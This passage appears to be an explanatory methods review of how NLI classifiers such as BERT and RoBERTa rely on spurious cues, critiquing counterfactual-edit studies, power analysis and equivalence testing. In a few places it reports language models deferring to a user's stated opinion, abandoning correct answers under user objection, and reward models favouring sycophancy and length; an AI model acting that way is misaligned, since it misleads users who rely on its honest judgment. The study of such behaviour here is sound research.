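attentiveness = altered pairs for which the predicted label changes / all altered pairs

A model that ignored the premise would score 0%. Elazar and colleagues tested models on ten datasets covering NLI, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. The table gives some of the scores for MNLI, the small NLI dataset RTE and the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0.

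| Fine-tuned model | MNLI | RTE | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 74.6% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.4% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| BERT-large | 64.3% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.8% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Flan-T5-base | 81.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Another version of T5 had the lowest MNLI score, 46.9%. BERT has the higher MNLI score among the base models and RoBERTa among the large ones, so neither is consistently better. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on part of the input depends mainly on the task and the data, and that Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion was too general. They also found that strong cues do not reliably lead to low attentiveness. On the reading comprehension datasets, models trained on only part of the input beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, more than on MNLI, but the models trained on complete inputs still scored above 95% for attentiveness.

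The contrast between RTE and MNLI comes partly from the metric. RTE has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and its score covers only pairs the model had labelled entailment. Replacing the premise with a random one removes most of the word overlap from such a pair, so a model that relied entirely on overlap would change its answer. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could score almost perfectly. The MNLI score also covers predicted contradictions. If BERT-base changed its answer for every predicted entailment, and entailments made up half of the cases, it must have kept its answer for about half of the contradictions.

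A model that keeps the label contradiction may still have used the premise. Neutral hypotheses in MNLI were written for their premises and usually share a topic with them, so a model trained on MNLI has had little chance to learn that unrelated sentences count as neutral. It might compare the two sentences, find that they don't match, and choose contradiction. Elazar and colleagues' retraining results fit this explanation. When they added randomly paired sentences labelled neutral to the training data, T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

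The training data also seem to matter. WANLI has the same three labels as MNLI but weaker hypothesis cues, and nearly all the models trained on datasets with such weak cues had high attentiveness scores.

### Prompted language models

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that were prompted with the task instead of fine-tuned on each dataset. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, from 2022) scored 92.9% for attentiveness on MNLI. The score fell to 66.0% with three examples, one for each label, and to 62.0% with nine, although ordinary accuracy improved. On RTE, attentiveness stayed at 99.5% or above.

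Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the benchmark. Memorisation alone would not explain the fall, because the model's weights were the same with and without the examples in the prompt. The examples may have led GPT-3 to use "neutral" only for related sentences. When they added unrelated pairs labelled neutral to the prompt, attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%.

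The odds ratio in a fine-tuned model's training set at least describes examples the model was trained on. A prompted model may not have been trained on the benchmark at all, in which case its response to a word like "not" comes from other text, where the word may have quite different associations. The model could respond strongly to a cue with an odds ratio of 1 in the benchmark, or not respond to one with an odds ratio of 10. The benchmark's odds ratio still affects the score, because a model that already tends to predict contradiction when it is given "not" will gain more from this tendency on a test set where the two often occur together.

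It is not always obvious whether a prompted model has learned from a benchmark. The original T5 models had been trained on GLUE, a collection of tasks that includes MNLI, before Elazar and colleagues prompted them. HANS has been public since 2019, so newer language models may have been trained on its sentences or on descriptions of its templates. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) still uses HANS, but reports the entailed and non-entailed halves separately, which at least shows whether a model generally prefers one label.

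Worked examples in the prompt have their own odds ratios, which can differ greatly from the benchmark's. Suppose a prompt contains nine random MNLI examples, three for each label. Negation words occur in about 32% of contradictions and 14% of other pairs. The chance that negation appears in at least one contradiction and in none of the other six examples is:

(1 − 0.684³) × 0.86⁶ ≈ 0.28

In about 28% of such prompts, negation perfectly predicts contradiction. In another 19%, negation appears only in the entailed or neutral examples, so the association is reversed. The benchmark's odds ratio is 2.86 in both cases.

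The wording of a prompt may also change a cue's effect on the model's answer, even though the cue's odds ratio in the dataset stays the same. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) uses five prompts to test models on NLI with metaphors. Some ask for "entailment" or "other", others ask for "yes" or "no", and one tells the model that it is an expert linguist. A claim about a prompted model's reliance on a cue therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the model.

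## Removing the cue by editing: BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI

When researchers compare examples with and without a cue, the sentences usually differ in other ways too. Counterfactual edits reduce this problem by rewriting an example to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. Researchers then compare the model's output for the two versions. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, for the ten cues that UNMASK had found in the dataset.

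### How UNMASK tests a cue

UNMASK starts from MNLI training examples that contain the cue and carry the label it is associated with.

1. GPT-4o receives an example, its label and a list of the cues in it. It rewrites the example to remove the cues and keep the label. The prompt forbids simply replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym. The code that detects the cue then runs on the new version to confirm that the cue is gone.
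2. Qwen3-32B reads the edited pair without seeing the label and chooses a label itself. If its answer differs from the original label, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again, with a limit of three refinements.
3. The BERT or RoBERTa model processes both versions. The probability shift is Δp = p(y | edited) − p(y | original), where y is the associated label. A negative shift means that the model gave the label a lower probability without the cue.

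Here is an invented pair to illustrate the steps. The premise is "The museum opens at nine each day except Monday."

| Version | Hypothesis | Model's probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The museum is not open on Tuesdays. | 96% |
| Edited | The museum is closed on Tuesdays. | 89% |

The code finds "not" in the first hypothesis and none of the 21 negation words in the second. Both hypotheses contradict the premise, so Qwen3-32B should answer "contradiction" for the edited pair. The probability shift is −7 points.

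Suppose four more pairs give shifts of −1, −22, +2 and −12 points. The mean of all five is −8 and the standard deviation is 9.5. A paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error:

t = −8 / (9.5 / √5) = −1.9

With five pairs, this corresponds to a p value of about 0.13.

Ravuru and Srivastava count a model as exploiting a cue if the average probability falls by more than 3 points, the p value is below 0.01 and the shift is in the right direction. The third condition is redundant because a fall is already in the right direction. The invented cue would fail because of its p value, but it would pass with the same mean and spread over many more pairs.

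### Results for the ten cues

The table lists the cues by odds ratio.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Not verified | Not verified |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "every" and "nothing", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | Verified | Not verified |
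| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Verified | Verified |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | Verified | Not verified |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Verified | Verified |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | Verified | Not verified |
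| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Verified | Verified |
| Shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Verified | Verified |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Verified | Verified |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Verified | Verified |

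Each verdict was the same for all three seeds. The shifts are averages over the seeds. Ravuru and Srivastava do not say which model the shifts come from, but it is probably BERT, because RoBERTa's shifts were smaller than 3 points for the three cues verified only on BERT.

The cue with the highest odds ratio was not verified on either model. Its average shift of −7.4 points was large enough to pass, but it was not statistically significant with only 27 pairs, so the edits may still have had an effect.

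The rank correlation between the cues' odds ratios and the sizes of their shifts is about −0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The cue with the largest shift, which is having more than two shared words, has an odds ratio of only 3.49. Coverage matches the order of the shifts better, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing cues for different labels. Among the six contradiction cues, the correlation between odds ratio and shift is about +0.4, though six cues are too few to show a trend. The three overlap cues have the largest shifts, and removing overlap usually changes more of the sentence than removing a "not" does.

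### How large a shift the odds ratio would predict

We can calculate how large the shifts would be if a model had learned the associations exactly as they occur in its training data. The calculation follows from a result by Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They assume that the cue and the content are unrelated among examples with the same label. The model's log-odds for label y are then the sum of a term for the content and a term for the cue, which they call λ:

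- cue present: λ₁ = ln [ p(cue | y) / p(cue | not y) ]
- cue absent: λ₀ = ln [ p(no cue | y) / p(no cue | not y) ]

The difference λ₁ − λ₀ is the logarithm of the odds ratio. Under these assumptions, removing a cue divides the model's odds for the label by the cue's odds ratio. The table shows how this would change the probability.

| Probability with the cue | After removing a cue with odds ratio 2.86 | After removing a cue with odds ratio 10.01 |
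|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 9% |
| 95% | 87% | 65% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

From the same starting probability, the cue with the highest odds ratio should produce a much larger shift than the negation words, but the measured shifts were about the same (−7.4 and −7.9 points). This suggests that BERT did not learn both associations at full strength, although the odds ratio of 10.01 is very uncertain.

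The expected shift also depends heavily on the model's starting confidence. Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 99% and uses the negation words exactly as their odds ratio implies. Removing the cue lowers the probability by about 2 points, so the model fails the 3-point criterion. If RoBERTa is more confident than BERT on these examples, its probabilities could shift less even if it relies on a cue equally, as measured in log-odds. Ravuru and Srivastava do not publish the starting probabilities. Matton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring shifts in log-odds.

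### Why RoBERTa passed the screening for all ten cues

All ten cues passed the earlier screening on RoBERTa, but only six passed the editing test. The other four may have passed the screening because of confounds. For example, the sentences with those cues may have been harder to interpret.

But the screening also uses conflicting examples, whereas the editing test uses examples where the cue points to the correct label, and a good model will often be nearly certain of those. If removing a negation word always divided RoBERTa's odds for contradiction by 2.86, a 30% probability of contradiction on a neutral pair would fall by 17 points, but a 99% probability on a clear contradiction would fall by only 2 points. A cue could therefore cause many mistakes on conflicting examples and still fail the editing test. Editing the conflicting examples as well would help to separate these explanations.

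RoBERTa's result for one cue is hard to reconcile with its result for negation words. The cue is "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise together with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, so every example with the cue also contains a negation word. RoBERTa's probability of contradiction fell when the edits removed negation words in general, but it hardly changed for examples with this cue. RoBERTa may depend on "not" more than on "no". Or some edits may have left "no" in place, since the code also counts the cue as removed when the four premise words disappear.

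### When the code says a cue is gone

The code checks for particular words, so an edit can pass even if the sentence still contains a similar cue. In the pair about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis ruled out pagoda-shaped temples because "no one knows this construction style". In Ravuru and Srivastava's published edit, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown".

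"Cannot" is a negation word, but the list of 21 words includes "can't" and not "cannot", so the code counts the negation cue as removed. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", edits like this one will make BERT's reliance on negation look smaller than it is. GPT-4o's prompt includes an instruction against this kind of substitution, but Qwen3-32B's prompt has instructions only about the label.

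### Removing several cues together

The Nepal edit also removed "all" from the premise in two places. It eliminated four of the ten cues at once, because UNMASK prompts GPT-4o to remove every target cue it finds in an example. The shift measured for one cue can therefore include the effects of removing others.

This could explain why the shifts for the six contradiction cues are so similar, between 6.7 and 10.1 points. Most of these cues usually involve a negation word in the hypothesis, and that word may cause much of each shift.

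Ravuru and Srivastava tested the cues separately on another dataset, CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 24.3 points when the edits removed interjections along with other cues, but the effect was no longer significant when the edits removed only the interjections (p = 0.068). Ravuru and Srivastava report no such test for MNLI, so the MNLI verdicts are better evidence about groups of cues than about single ones.

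They describe each shift as an upper limit on the cue's own contribution, which is true only if nothing else in the edit pushes the probability the other way. For example, rewriting a contradiction often reduces its word overlap with the premise. Overlap makes both models favour entailment, so reducing it could raise the probability of contradiction and hide part of the effect of removing "not".

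To separate the effects of "all" and "no" in the Nepal pair, researchers would need four versions: one with both words, one with only "all", one with only "no", and one with neither. If removing "all" had no effect either with or without "no" present, the shift would be due to the negation.

### Whether the edits kept the correct label

A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits, five for each cue. The label was clearly unchanged in 45 of them, or 90% (95% interval about 79% to 96%). In the other five, the edit narrowed or softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Ravuru and Srivastava count these five as failures, but say that all 50 would pass under a more lenient reading.

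A few faulty edits could produce a shift as large as those in the table. Suppose a perfect model gives contradiction a probability of 95%, and one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair. If the model correctly lowers its probability to 5% for those pairs, the average falls by 9 points, more than the 7.9 points for negation words. The doubtful edits in the audit were subtler, but a fall of just over 30 points in a tenth of the pairs would pass the 3-point criterion.

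The RoBERTa results make this explanation less likely for some cues. RoBERTa received the same edited pairs as BERT, so its predictions should also shift if an edit changes the correct label. For the cue that combines "is" or a similar word with "no", RoBERTa's average hardly moved (t = −0.11), so faulty edits probably don't explain much of BERT's shift. The comparison doesn't provide similar evidence for the negation words or word overlap, because both models' probabilities fell.

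The shift also varies widely between pairs. For one of the BERT models, t was −5.75 for negation words over 421 pairs. If its mean shift was close to −7.9 points, the standard deviation was about 28 points, so the probability must have changed by far more than 8 points in some pairs. BERT may depend on "not" mainly in pairs that are hard for it to classify, or a few of the edits may have changed the label. Checking by hand the pairs where the probability fell most could show which explanation is more likely.

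### Rewriting without removing the cue

The probability a model gives the correct label can also fall just because the wording is new. BERT and RoBERTa had trained on the original pairs, which came from the MNLI training data, but had not seen the edited versions. Training tends to make a model more confident about the exact examples it has seen, so almost any rewrite might lower this probability a little.

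In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The gender edits alone would have made the model look sensitive to gender, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

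The amount of rewriting can also affect a model's answers. On one medical triage question, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. This comparison is especially relevant to the overlap cues, because GPT-4o may have to rewrite most of a sentence to leave no more than two shared words, and some of the 15-point shift could come from that rewriting.

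Ravuru and Srivastava report no control of this kind. UNMASK averages rises and falls in probability, so random changes tend to cancel out, which makes it less vulnerable than a count of changed answers. But the average would still be biased if rewriting usually lowered the probability of the correct label.

Researchers have used several kinds of control:

- *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which tests image classifiers, includes a "sham edit" that goes through the same editing process but keeps the cue.
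- *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses small neutral changes, such as "said" to "stated" or "Monday" to "Tuesday".
- *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, rewrites the text a second time to undo the first change. The scores should return to their original distribution, but they did not, which suggests that the rewrites had changed other things as well.

For negation words, a sham edit could reword the rest of the hypothesis and keep "not". For overlap, it could replace a shared word in both sentences, for example "dogs" with "canines", which keeps the overlap the same. The shift due to the cue would then be the difference between the shifts caused by the real edit and the sham edit.

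Some effects remain after comparison with a control. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5. This shift was highly significant, although the gender edits changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the control paraphrases did.

### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to BERT models trained on two datasets of film reviews, SST-2 (mostly single sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). Each text is labeled positive or negative, and UNMASK found cues such as "superb", "stupid" and "not enough".

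| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds ratio of the ten cues | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Cues with enough examples to test | 5 | 8 |
| Cues verified | 0 | 0 |
| Average shift (points) | −0.26 | −0.67 |

On average, these odds ratios are about as high as those in MNLI, but the edits hardly changed BERT's output. This is further evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee a large shift, though it comes from a single seed.

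This result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment vocabulary. Each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so a negative review still had to sound negative after "stupid" was removed. Suppose an edit changes "a stupid, boring film" to "a boring film that insults its audience". A classifier that only adds up scores for individual words could still classify the review as negative because of "boring" and "insults". IMDB reviews are also long, about 231 tokens on average, so other words often express the same opinion.

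Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because sentiment words express what the label describes. They contrast this with negation in NLI, which they call logically independent of the label. They overstate the contrast: Joshi and colleagues found that removing a negation often changes the correct label in NLI.

In both tasks, an edit must remove particular words but keep the meaning. The results suggest that BERT's output depended more on exact wording in MNLI than in the film reviews. The tiny sentiment shifts show that rewriting does not always lower BERT's probability, but this is only a rough control for MNLI because the task and texts are so different.

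### Keeping the cue and changing the label

Some recent studies do the opposite of UNMASK and edit an example so that the correct label changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) kept SNLI hypotheses that contained strong cues and used GPT-5-mini to edit the premises. Two language models had to approve each edit. Every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction before the edits, but only half were in the finished test set of 468 pairs of examples.

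ELECTRA-Small, a pre-trained model fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 89.4% on the ordinary validation set and 81.6% on this new one. It labelled both the original and the edited version correctly in 63.5% of the pairs. Román Jaimes takes the difference between 81.6% and 63.5% as a sign that the model is often right for the wrong reasons. But a model with an independent 81.6% chance of being right on each version would get both right only about 67% of the time, which accounts for much of the difference.

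The two scores together imply that the model got both versions wrong in about 0.3% of pairs, compared with 3.4% if the mistakes were independent. We would expect this if the unchanged hypothesis pushed the model towards the same answer twice, because one of the two answers would often be right. The same result could also occur if the originals were easy and nearly all the mistakes were on the edited versions. Román Jaimes does not give separate accuracies for the originals and the edited versions.

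Researchers can also add a cue. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) tests models on NLI pairs with "not" or a similar word added to the main verb of one or both sentences. On the MNLI version, RoBERTa-base labelled 67.1% correctly and BERT-base 63.5%. Both scores are far below the models' usual MNLI accuracy, so the models seem to have trouble interpreting negation. But adding negation often changes the correct label, and accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes were predictions of contradiction.

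### Edits to inputs for language models and reward models

The same method works for models that were never fine-tuned on the dataset. Matton and colleagues asked six language models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The cue was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". They arranged the test data so that the opinion tended to be wrong.

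Without any fine-tuning, the models scored a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one 11% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When Matton and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over three versions of the input (one for each opinion, including "unsure"), the figure rose to 61%. The models had evidently been following the opinion, although nobody could have predicted this from an odds ratio in a fine-tuning dataset.

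*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses edited answers to test preference models, which score answers in place of a human judge. It reports that the models were biased towards five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. This is more direct evidence about such models than the odds ratios from RewardBench 2, because it includes the models' own scores. But the edits follow fixed rules and may not represent all the ways these features occur in ordinary answers.

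## How strong is the evidence that a model ignores a cue?

When removing a cue hardly changes a model's output, the model may not rely on the cue, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the change. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten MNLI cues and reached five negative verdicts, one for BERT and four for RoBERTa. In each case, the cue did not meet their criteria for reliance, which include an average fall of more than 3 points and a p value below 0.01.

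They conclude from these failures that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a feature, because the cue with an odds ratio of 10.01 failed on both models. They also describe RoBERTa as "immune" to three cues that BERT exploits. The evidence for these claims varies widely from cue to cue.

### A rejected cue with a larger effect than an accepted one

The standard error in a paired t-test gets smaller as the number of pairs (n) grows, so the same average shift can pass with many pairs and fail with few. The standardised effect size d removes the influence of n:

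d = mean shift / standard deviation = t / √n

Ravuru and Srivastava publish n, t and p for one seed of each model. The table gives their figures for the six contradiction cues. The values of d are calculated from those figures and shown without minus signs.

| Cue | Pairs | BERT: d | BERT: p | RoBERTa: d | RoBERTa: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in hypothesis | 421 | 0.28 | below 0.0001 | 0.21 | below 0.0001 |
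| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | 152 | 0.37 | below 0.0001 | 0.22 | 0.0075 |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none" | 78 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| "And", "but" or "however" with "never" or "always" | 75 | 0.39 | 0.0011 | 0.19 | 0.099 |
| Opposite absolutes | 47 | 0.41 | 0.0073 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" with "never", "none" or "no" | 27 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

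The last row shows the cue with the odds ratio of 10.01. On BERT, it has a slightly larger d than the negation words and nearly the same average shift (−7.4 points versus −7.9). Ravuru and Srivastava accepted the negation words and rejected this cue because they had 421 pairs for the negation words and 27 for this cue. With 421 pairs and the same d, this cue would have had a t of about −6.5.

The verdicts closely follow the sample sizes across all ten cues. BERT passed for every cue with at least 47 pairs and failed for the one with 27. RoBERTa passed for every cue with at least 93 pairs and failed for every cue with 78 or fewer. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the failures reflect small samples or real differences in reliance, since a model also has fewer chances to learn a rare cue.

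### How likely the test was to detect an effect

The power of a test is the chance that it gives a significant result when an effect of a certain size exists. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test of the rare cue on BERT was underpowered, and report a power of 0.34. That figure matches a significance threshold of 0.05, but they used 0.01 for their verdicts. At 0.01, the power is about 0.13 to 0.15, depending on the approximation. If the true effect were as large as the one they measured, a study of this size would miss it about six times out of seven.

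The number of pairs needed for 80% power at that threshold is approximately:

n = (2.58 + 0.84)² / 0.316² ≈ 117

A small correction for using a t-test brings this to about 120.

The small effect size and an interval that includes zero are "consistent with genuine non-exploitation", as Ravuru and Srivastava argue, but the same data are just as consistent with reliance on the cue. The effect is not small by the standards of their own table, and a 95% interval includes zero whenever p is above 0.05, so the interval adds nothing to the p value. Their power figure adds nothing either, because they calculated it from the observed effect. Any study with 27 pairs and a p value of 0.11 would have the same power by that method.

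A mean of −7.4 points and a t of −1.64 imply a standard error of about 4.5 points and a standard deviation of about 23, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2. These figures are approximate because the published mean covers three seeds and the t value comes from one.

With that standard error, the average would have had to fall by about 12.5 points for p to be below 0.01. Only two of the nine cues that passed on BERT have shifts that large. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large observed shift can be significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presented evidence that underpowered experiments were widespread in language processing research, and warned that significant improvements found in small samples will often be exaggerated or have the wrong sign.

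The agreement between seeds does not make up for the small number of pairs, because Ravuru and Srivastava used the same 27 edited pairs for all three seeds and both models. If those pairs happen to be unusual, that affects all six tests. The three seeds show how much the result varies between training runs, but counting their results as 81 independent pairs would make the result look more precise than it is.

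### The three cues that RoBERTa is said to ignore

The evidence that RoBERTa is "immune" to three cues comes from more pairs, but only one of those cues has an effect close to zero. That cue combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, and its t is −0.11 over 78 pairs. The same edits significantly lowered BERT's probability, so they can reveal reliance in at least one model.

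The other two cues have d values of 0.19 and 0.20, almost the same as the 0.21 for the negation words, which RoBERTa supposedly exploits. If Ravuru and Srivastava had tested the negation words on RoBERTa with 75 pairs and found the same d, t would have been about −1.8 and the negation words would have failed the test.

They can reasonably reply that RoBERTa's average shifts for all three cues were below 3 points in every seed, so the cues would have failed even if the results had been significant. The size of the shift in points also describes the model's behaviour more directly than d does, because a small shift can have the same d as a large one if it varies less between pairs.

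But the true average could be 3 points or more even if the observed average is below 3. If the observed shift were −2.5 points, the cue with "and" and "never" would have a standard error of 1.5 and a 95% interval from −5.5 to +0.5. For opposite absolutes, the interval would be about −6.1 to +1.1. Ravuru and Srivastava do not publish RoBERTa's actual averages, so we cannot calculate the real intervals.

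The paper also doesn't report RoBERTa's average for the negation words. It must be a fall of more than 3 points, but it could be −3.1 or −6. The difference between a cue that RoBERTa "exploits" and one to which it is "immune" might therefore be very small.

The published figures may also contain a copying error. For the cue of more than two shared words, BERT and RoBERTa have the same t (−4.84) and the same p (4.5 × 10⁻⁶). Two models could produce identical values, but an error seems more likely. Such an error would not affect the negative verdicts.

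### Significant for one model but not for the other

Ravuru and Srivastava report a difference between BERT and RoBERTa as a finding, but they infer it from separate tests in which a cue was significant for BERT and not for RoBERTa. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) explains why this inference fails. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. Only the first estimate is significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two studies could easily have measured the same effect.

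This can happen even when the p values are far apart. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p values of 0.2 and 0.005, which correspond to z-scores of 1.28 and 2.81. If they come from identical, independent experiments, the results differ by only (2.81 − 1.28)/√2, or about 1.1 standard errors.

Opposite absolutes in MNLI are almost the same case, with p values of 0.17 for RoBERTa and 0.0073 for BERT. The t values are −1.38 and −2.81, which would put the models about 1.0 standard error apart under Gelman's assumptions. Those assumptions don't quite fit, because both models received the same pairs and RoBERTa's shifts probably vary less than BERT's.

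Using the same pairs allows a better test. For each pair j, researchers can subtract RoBERTa's shift from BERT's, then run a paired t-test on the differences:

D_j = Δp_j(BERT) − Δp_j(RoBERTa)

The table extends the five invented pairs from the editing example to a second model.

| Pair | BERT's shift | RoBERTa's shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −22 | −12 | −10 |
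| 4 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | −12 | −6 | −6 |
| Mean | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Standard error | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Treating the two columns as unrelated would give the difference a standard error of about 4.9. The paired calculation gives 1.9 because the pairs with large shifts for BERT also have large shifts for RoBERTa, and subtracting one shift from the other removes this shared variation.

We can only guess at the result for the real data. If RoBERTa's average shift for opposite absolutes were −2.5 points, it would differ from BERT's −10.1 by 7.6 points. If the two models' shifts were uncorrelated across pairs, the standard error would be about 4.0 and the p value about 0.06. If their correlation were 0.5, the standard error would be about 3.1 and the p value about 0.02. RoBERTa may well rely on this cue less than BERT does, but neither p value would meet the study's threshold of 0.01.

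In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on two language models. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, and moved an instruction about the answer's format from the objection to the original question. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, this move raised the rate by 19.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The two shifts differed significantly (p = 0.0059), although the shift for Qwen3-4B alone was not significant (p = 0.10).

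When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with a higher-precision version of Qwen3-4B, the shift was −11.1 points (p = 0.0455), so calling that second result "no effect" would have been a mistake.

### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect, so it can only provide evidence against that assumption. To argue that a model ignores a cue, researchers need a test that starts from the assumption that there is an effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST).

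No finite sample can show that an effect is exactly zero. Researchers therefore choose a margin Δ, such that any effect smaller than Δ is too small to matter. They then test whether the data rule out a shift of −Δ or lower, and whether they rule out a shift of +Δ or higher:

t_L = (mean shift + Δ) / standard error
t_U = (mean shift − Δ) / standard error

At a significance level of 0.05 with a large sample, t_L must be above 1.65 and t_U below −1.65. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and +Δ.

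Suppose 500 pairs have an average shift of −0.5 points and a standard deviation of 23, and the margin is 3 points. The standard error is 23/√500, or 1.03, so t_L is 2.4 and t_U is −3.4. Both tests succeed, so any average shift is probably smaller than 3 points. With only 78 pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, t_L would be 0.96 and t_U would be −1.3, and both tests would fail.

Lakens notes that combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. The table shows them with an equivalence margin of 3 points. The BERT intervals are calculated from published figures, and the other two results are invented, with a standard deviation of 23.

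| Result | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, negation words: −7.9 points, 421 pairs | −10.2 to −5.6 | −10.6 to −5.2 | There is a shift, and it is larger than 3 points |
| BERT, rare cue: −7.4 points, 27 pairs | −15.1 to +0.3 | −16.7 to +1.9 | Undetermined |
| Invented: −0.5 points, 500 pairs | −2.2 to +1.2 | −2.5 to +1.5 | Any shift is smaller than 3 points |
| Invented: −1.5 points, 2,000 pairs | −2.3 to −0.7 | −2.5 to −0.5 | There is a shift, but it is smaller than 3 points |

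UNMASK's criteria would give the last three results the same verdict, "not verified".

### Why a convincing negative result takes about 500 pairs

Lakens also gives a formula for the sample size. For paired data, when the true effect is zero, it becomes:

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² × (SD/Δ)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a significance level of 0.05, and z_β/2 is 1.282 for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 23 points and a margin of 3:

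n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (23/3)² ≈ 503

At UNMASK's stricter level of 0.01, the test would need about 765 pairs. It would need even more if the true shift were not exactly zero, because the shift would then be closer to one edge of the margin.

A study that checks only for a fall of 3 points or more in the probability needs one of the two tests. Replacing z_β/2 with 0.84 then gives about 363 pairs. That may be enough for UNMASK, which counts only falls as reliance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 for two-sided claims as well. With that value and a true difference of zero, each test has an 80% chance of success, but the chance that both succeed is only about 60%.

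The required number of pairs also depends heavily on the standard deviation of the shifts, which may be smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT. For the two "immune" cues with d near 0.2, an average shift below 3 points implies a standard deviation below about 16. With a standard deviation of 15, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would need about 214 pairs, still far more than the 75 and 47 available.

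### Choosing the margin

A wide enough margin makes almost any result look like the absence of an effect, so researchers need to justify the margin they choose. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a medical example in which a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale for back pain is about where patients start to feel slightly better. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7.

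The result can depend on the choice of margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the models' loss, and all ten did when the margin was 0.03.

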